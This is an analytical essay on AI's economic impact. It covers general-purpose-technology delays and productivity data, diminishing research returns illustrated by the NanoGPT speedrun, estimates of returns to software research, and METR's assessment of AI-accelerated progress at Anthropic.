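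Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether unrecorded AI investment could explain why the American economy had grown more slowly since 2010 than before the financial crisis. The gap was 0.55 percentage points a year, worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies' recorded AI investment was $26 billion to $39 billion, so unrecorded investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times as large to fill the gap. They thought this plausible, because an earlier study had found that investors valued a dollar of computer equipment at up to $11.80. But AI spending had been far lower a few years before, so it could hardly explain the slow growth of the early 2010s.

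"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates hidden investment from how far a company's stock market value exceeds its recorded assets. The method is clever but risky for AI, because a stock market bubble would look the same as a large amount of useful hidden capital.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a J-curve using data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, collected with the US Census Bureau, rather than stock prices. Firms that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and gained later. In the meantime, they accumulated half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. The early dip therefore seems to include real disruption as well as mismeasurement. These firms used AI in production before ChatGPT existed, and an office that adopts a chatbot may face less disruption.

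### A category defined with hindsight

Crafts quotes a standard definition of a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much scope for improvement and "eventually" comes to be widely used. Nobody can check that second condition in advance, and nuclear power could easily have made a list of such technologies in 1960. The category is also loose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a list of candidates that includes mass production and the factory system, which are ways of organising work. An economist who has already decided that AI belongs on the list can read weak productivity figures as the early part of a J-curve, but a technology that was never going to pay off would produce the same figures.

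Crafts is also sceptical of explaining a whole era through one invention. He estimates that the weaker contribution from steam engines and railways could have lowered annual efficiency growth in late nineteenth-century Britain by only about 0.1 percentage points, although some economists blamed a slowdown in that period on the exhaustion of gains from steam.

Defenders of the concept reply that the cases have a lot in common. David, in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, answered critics who saw little resemblance between electrification and computerisation. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found the two eras similar, though electricity spread more widely and the productivity slowdown was worse with computers. The idea that users need time to adapt seems sound. But the delay was about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and a handful of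 cases is too few to establish a normal length.

### Is it the Transformer, machine learning or computing?

A forecast based on these delays also depends on when the clock started. The table adds electricity's 40 years to three possible starting points.

| General-purpose technology | Starting point | 40 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | First microprocessor, 1971 | 2011 |
| Machine learning | Neural networks on graphics processors, 2012 | 2052 |
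| The Transformer | "Attention Is All You Need", 2017 | 2057 |

If the general-purpose technology is computing, most of the delay has passed. Firms already have computers, networks and digital records, and AI is a late improvement that they can put to use quickly. If it is machine learning, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed, firms are still near the start, and today's weak figures are a poor guide to the eventual gains. Counting from the Transformer instead puts the expected gains only slightly later, but it makes the forecast depend on one design. If attention reached its limits, we would expect the economic gains to run out sooner too.

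The Transformer is the least convincing general-purpose technology of the three. Suppose a bank has connected a language model to its records, trained its staff to use it and written rules for checking its answers. If the supplier replaced attention with something else, the bank would keep all of that, because those investments depend only on having a model that can read and write, whatever is inside it. The Transformer is more like high-pressure steam, a big improvement within a broader technology.

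The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) suggests that AI as a whole may prove to be the most general general-purpose technology. For a forecast, it is probably most useful to define the technology as machine learning, including whatever replaces the Transformer. Computing is already in wide use, which is a good reason to expect a delay shorter than 40 years.

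### AI use and measured productivity

People took up AI unusually fast. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using it by late 2024, ahead of personal computers and the internet at the same stage. Firms have been slower to use it in depth. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that more than half of their firms had invested in AI. An updated version describes this adoption as shallow at most firms and consisting mostly of subscriptions.

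Unlike a factory switching to electricity, a firm that rents AI has no working steam plant to scrap, so David's main reason for delay hardly applies. The firm still has to change how people work, which can be hard, as the software industry shows. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced code faster, but the firms' output of software rose by less. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, included more comments and led to more requests for revision.

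Suppose a change to a program takes five hours to write and five to review. If AI halves the writing time, the same staff can complete a third more changes. If review time also rises to six hours, the gain falls to 18 percent. Speeding up one machine did little for a factory still laid out around a steam engine, and programming teams may likewise have to reorganise before they get the full benefit.

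Some companies seem to have started benefiting from AI. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that AI investment was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years but not in the decade before. For public companies between 2018 and 2024, one standard deviation more AI investment was associated with about one extra percentage point of growth a year, according to the University of Maryland's *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*. The gains built up over several years and were concentrated in firms that used AI to build lasting know-how and better processes, as the J-curve would predict. However, well-run companies may both invest more in AI and grow faster for other reasons, so AI may have caused less of the difference than it seems.

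The national figures are much harder to interpret. American output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than in the 2010s, when Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* puts growth at about 1.5 percent a year, roughly half the rate of the boom from 1995 to 2004. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that this pickup mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI's own effect is still small.

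In March, Goldman Sachs similarly found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that by November, output per worker was rising fast in a few American industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrank.

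Spending on AI also affects GDP directly, before anyone becomes more productive by using it. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, with a large contribution from AI investment, but much of the money went on imported equipment, which reduced the net effect (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effects indirectly. In the baseline model, AI is associated with higher productivity.

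Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are no more certain. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, explains that in 2024 Daron Acemoglu used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel but got very different results because his assumptions differed from theirs.

### Technical and economic gains can move apart

In Crafts's table, the cost of steam power fell by 3.5 percent a year between 1850 and 1870 and half as fast over the next 40 years. Stationary engines nevertheless added slightly more to productivity growth in the later period, because industry used many more of them. The same could happen with AI. If AI accounts for 0.2 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 50 percent cheaper in a year, the direct saving is 0.1 percent of the economy's costs. If its share later reaches 5 percent and its price falls by only 10 percent a year, the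 direct saving is 0.5 percent, five times as large.

Much of the gain could also come from models that already exist. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but stress that its contribution to growth depends on how quickly that rise happens. A 20 percent increase in output per hour would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it took ten years, but less than 0.5 if it took 40.

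Fast technical progress can delay economic gains. A company that redesigns its work around this year's model may have to do it again next year, so it has some reason to wait. Productivity statistics are therefore poor evidence of whether the Transformer is still yielding technical gains. The small effect on productivity so far is compatible with the rapid technical progress of 2026, and a productivity boom in the 2030s could come from models that had hardly improved for years.

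## Is it getting harder to find improvements?

A technology can improve at a steady rate for decades while each improvement takes more research than the last. In AI, improvements seem to get harder to find when the problem stays narrow. But AI companies have increased their research effort so fast that progress has sped up anyway. How long that can continue depends on whether AI can supply the extra effort, and on how much researchers can discover without using more and more computing power.

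### The research behind Moore's law

The best-known study of this question is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They start from a simple identity:

rate of improvement = research productivity × number of researchers

They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A company that spends $100 million when such a worker earns $100,000 therefore counts as having 1,000 researchers.

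Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled steadily, about every two years. But keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in crop breeding and medicine. They estimate that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

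These results depend on counting every doubling as the same amount of progress. Going from 2,300 transistors to 4,600 took much less research than going from 40 billion to 80 billion, but the later step added 17 million times as many transistors. If we count transistors added per researcher, productivity rose about a millionfold. Economists naturally use percentages because they measure growth that way. Claims that AI research has become less productive depend on a similar choice of unit.

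Research spending is also an imperfect measure of the number of researchers. Some of it pays for equipment, so dividing spending by wages counts an expensive machine as a large team. Chip companies also worked on power use and reliability, which a count of transistors leaves out. Rival companies often solve the same problem separately, so productivity can fall because of duplicated work even if ideas are no harder to find. These problems could explain part of an 18-fold increase, but hardly all of it.

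### How progress can speed up while ideas get harder to find

Suppose each doubling of training efficiency takes a laboratory 50 percent more research than the one before. The first doubling takes 100 researcher-years, the second 150, and the third 225. The laboratory doubles its research effort every year.

| Year | Researcher-years | Doublings of efficiency | Gain during the year | Doublings per 100 researcher-years |
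|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 2.0× | 1.00 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.22 | 2.3× | 0.61 |
| 3 | 400 | 1.44 | 2.7× | 0.36 |
| 4 | 800 | 1.57 | 3.0× | 0.20 |

In year two, for example, researchers spend 150 researcher-years completing the second doubling and the other 50 covering 22 percent of the third. Between the first year and the fourth, research productivity falls to a fifth of its initial level, but progress per year rises by more than half.

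If the laboratory then keeps its effort at 800 researcher-years, it manages only 0.96 doublings in year five and 0.70 in year six.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Research productivity at AI companies is hard to measure because they change so many things at once. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun holds most of them fixed. Contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text. They all use eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the fastest run wins. They can't use larger models or better text, so nearly all progress has to come from refining the network, the training algorithm and the software. The contest's code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, lists the successive records.

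| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 31× |
| June 2026 | 1 minute 17 seconds | 35× |

Several of the largest steps came in the first six months:

- Better learning-rate settings and rotary position codes cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4.
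- The Muon optimiser, a new training algorithm, cut it from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.
- A group of small changes to the network, including a different activation function, cut it from 22.3 minutes to 15.2.
- FlexAttention, a software tool for computing attention over selected parts of a text, helped cut it from 7.2 minutes to 5.0.

Muon changes how training adjusts each matrix of parameters. An ordinary adjustment G can push much harder in some directions than in others. Mathematically, one can write it as

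G = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe the directions and Σ contains the strength of the push in each. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. If the original adjustment had strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, all three become 1, so the model also learns from directions that the strongest one would otherwise have drowned out. Muon's first record wasn't the largest step in the contest, but the idea proved useful far beyond it. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted it.

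### Are the later records worth less?

The first 20 records cut the time by an average of about 13 percent each, to about three minutes. The next 57, up to March 2026, cut it by an average of only 1.3 percent each. By 2025, contestants also needed more code for smaller gains. This looks like a strong case of diminishing returns.

However, many of the early gains came from existing ideas. Up to March 2026, techniques that contestants copied from earlier papers and software made training about 6.7 times as fast, and techniques they adapted made it 3.0 times as fast. Ideas invented for the contest made it only 1.6 times as fast. This division depends on judgments about where each idea came from, but contestants were clearly catching up with published research at first. Once they had caught up, they had to find more of the improvements themselves. About a third of the records after January 2025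 relied on ideas invented for the contest, compared with only one of the first 20.

The average gain per record has stayed about the same since January 2025, with little sign of further decline, and the work behind each record apparently hasn't changed much either. Two frequent contributors estimate that each 1 percent cut in training time takes roughly 16 hours of work. At that rate, halving the time takes about 1,100 hours, or a little over half a year of full-time work. This is a rough estimate based on two people's experience, and the contest has no complete list of failed attempts.

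The NanoGPT speedrun record stood near three minutes for about half a year before it began to fall again. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that the code already included a long list of optimisations by then, and that many of the improvements that produced the next 20 percent drop had not appeared elsewhere.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that almost all of the speed-up came from needing fewer operations, and that using the processors more efficiently added only a factor of about 1.1. Changes to the network contributed more than any other category, but the changes he counts are small ones, such as new activation functions and skip connections, and none replace the Transformer. Most records in the contest's medium-sized track improved only modestly on the previous one.

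The contest started from methods resembling those of 2019, so its two years covered several years of the field's progress. Spread over 2019 to 2026, the gain is a factor of about 1.6 a year. That is much slower than most estimates for AI as a whole, but the contest leaves out better data, larger models and reinforcement learning. Gundlach also found no innovation in the contest whose value clearly grows with compute. The gains were similar or slightly smaller in larger models, and some of the tricks probably work only at one size.

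### AI contestants

AI agents have also begun to set records. In May 2026, Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported that agents had beaten the human record in a version of the contest devoted to training algorithms, using about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and relied on human records to keep improving. One agent sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

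In June, an AI system from the company Recursive cut the main record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026). That 3 percent improvement is larger than the recent average. These results suggest that AI can already do much of the testing behind small refinements. They are weaker evidence that it could find another advance like Muon, and weaker still that it could replace attention with something better.

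### Returns to software research

Economists summarise how quickly ideas get harder to find with a number called the returns to research, r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If doubling the effort quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

In the laboratory example, r approaches 1.7. For chips, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while yearly research effort doubled about four times. If cumulative effort grew at a similar rate, r was about 5. So ideas can get much harder to find by Bloom's measure even while returns to cumulative effort remain high.

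The value of r matters most if AI does the research. Suppose AI systems do all of it on a fixed number of chips, and software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. Let A be software efficiency and R cumulative research. With suitable units,

A = Rʳ

dR/dt = A = Rʳ

The growth rate of cumulative research is then Rʳ divided by R, or R^(r−1). When r is above 1, this rate rises as research accumulates, so progress speeds itself up. When r is below 1, it falls. Each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

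| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 22.4 months |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| r = 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

The case where r is above 1 is often called a software intelligence explosion. It couldn't continue forever, because r would fall as software approached whatever limits exist. Even if r is below 1, handing research over to AI could greatly speed up progress at first, but progress would then slow.

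### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

Epoch AI describes the published estimates of r as very uncertain, with ranges that include values above and below 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. AI-run research would soon slow down if r were 0.4, while at 3.6 each doubling of cumulative research would take about a sixth as long as the previous one.

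A simple calculation shows why the range is so wide. When efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Suppose research effort doubles every year:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research caused all of it | r if research caused half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Many estimates of r assume that efficiency improves threefold a year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have pointed out that this may be too low, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI now puts it closer to tenfold, which would roughly double r. But if half of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) appeared only because companies applied old inventions to larger training runs, only the other half should be attributed to research. With threefold progress, that correction alone lowers r from well above 1 to below 1.

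Past measurements of efficiency gains can't settle which correction is larger. The amount of research is also uncertain, because laboratories rarely publish how many people and how much compute they use to improve their methods.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to look inside a company where AI already does much of the work. The most detailed public attempt is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic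 gave it free use of the company's models for the work.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' models.

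The evidence for acceleration also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz points out that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the speed of progress. The acceleration is much clearer with Anthropic's unreleased models included.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, so AI has mostly sped up human researchers so far.

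These conclusions are hard to check. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That finding bears most directly on whether ideas are getting harder to find, but outsiders can't see the analysis behind it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

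Public evidence therefore reasonably supports the measurement of 1.9, at least for tasks with clear answers, but the share credited to AI rests mainly on METR's judgment.

### How much more research did it take to double the pace?

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the amount of research much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

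Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. Suppose each contributed half of the past pace of improvement. If training runs keep growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates a factor of two to three.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute stays fixed, progress in methods grows only with the square root of labour. Tripling progress would then take nine times the labour, and Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

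Under these assumptions, a tenfold increase in research labour only doubled the pace of progress. By Bloom's measure, research productivity would have fallen by 80 percent. If we count only the human researchers, though, each now produces more progress than before. Both can be true. Progress per human researcher is the more useful measure for a company that can buy AI labour cheaply, but Bloom's measure shows how much more of that labour the company will need for the next doubling.

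Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less of the credit. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55 percent of METR's 80 percent would put AI labour's share at about 44 percent. Tadepalli also concludes that the share falls below half.

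This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can run more experiments without making its final training runs grow faster. Anthropic's total spending on compute has risen quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes the cost of serving customers, and steady fourfold annual growth can't explain why progress sped up. Tadepalli's argument holds only if compute for experiments has grown faster than it used to, which is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show it.

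### Could AI research continue on fixed compute?

The same formula implies a higher threshold for a software intelligence explosion. If compute for experiments stays fixed and only labour grows with software efficiency (A), research effort grows as A^0.55. Progress then speeds itself up only if 0.55 × r exceeds 1, which requires r to be above about 1.8. Many of the published estimates of r are lower. Better algorithms might let experiments need less compute, which would bring the threshold back towards 1.

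Some improvements may be almost impossible to discover without large experiments. Suppose a company has 10²⁶ operations to use for research. It can run 10,000 experiments of 10²² operations or 100 experiments of 10²⁴. Ten times as many researchers could choose and design those experiments better, but they couldn't run more of them. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A researcher who can run only small tests would keep following false leads and might reject ideas that work only in large models.

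Past efficiency gains probably depended heavily on larger training runs. Forethought estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 if developers had kept training runs at 10¹⁸ operations. Over the longer period that Gundlach uses, efficiency doubles about every 18 months with compute held fixed. Nearly all of that progress comes from the switch to the Transformer, so a lab that already had the Transformer would have gained far less.

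But the same evidence can support a more optimistic forecast. Forethought suggests that new improvements become available to find as compute grows. Researchers may have found most of the ideas that help at 10¹⁸ operations but only begun to look for those that help at 10²⁷, because few people have ever had that much compute. If so, a large group of AI researchers could find many improvements without more compute, especially if companies had recently expanded their computing power.

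More compute can also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody has invented the Transformer by 2026, and someone then builds a very poor version of it. If a good Transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2026 scale, the poor version might still be 100 times as efficient, which would be an obvious improvement. In a small experiment, a well-tuned LSTM could easily have beaten the poor Transformer.

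If the best ideas depend on scale, limiting the size of training runs to slow AI down would also slow the discovery of better methods. Restricting research while letting compute grow would probably not stop people from finding them.

Epoch AI's Ho thinks compute will probably prevent an explosion, but he allows that AI might find improvements that need no extra training compute, for instance by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects reinforcement learning depends on scale too, but nobody has measured how its efficiency gain changes with compute.

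For pretraining, the objection seems strong over the long run, because the two largest known improvements to the network, the Transformer and mixture of experts, both became more valuable as models grew. It is weaker over the next year or two. Magic's 500-fold efficiency gain came from tens of modest changes. AI agents are already fairly good at testing such changes, and the leading companies have far more compute for these tests now than when they chose most of their current methods.
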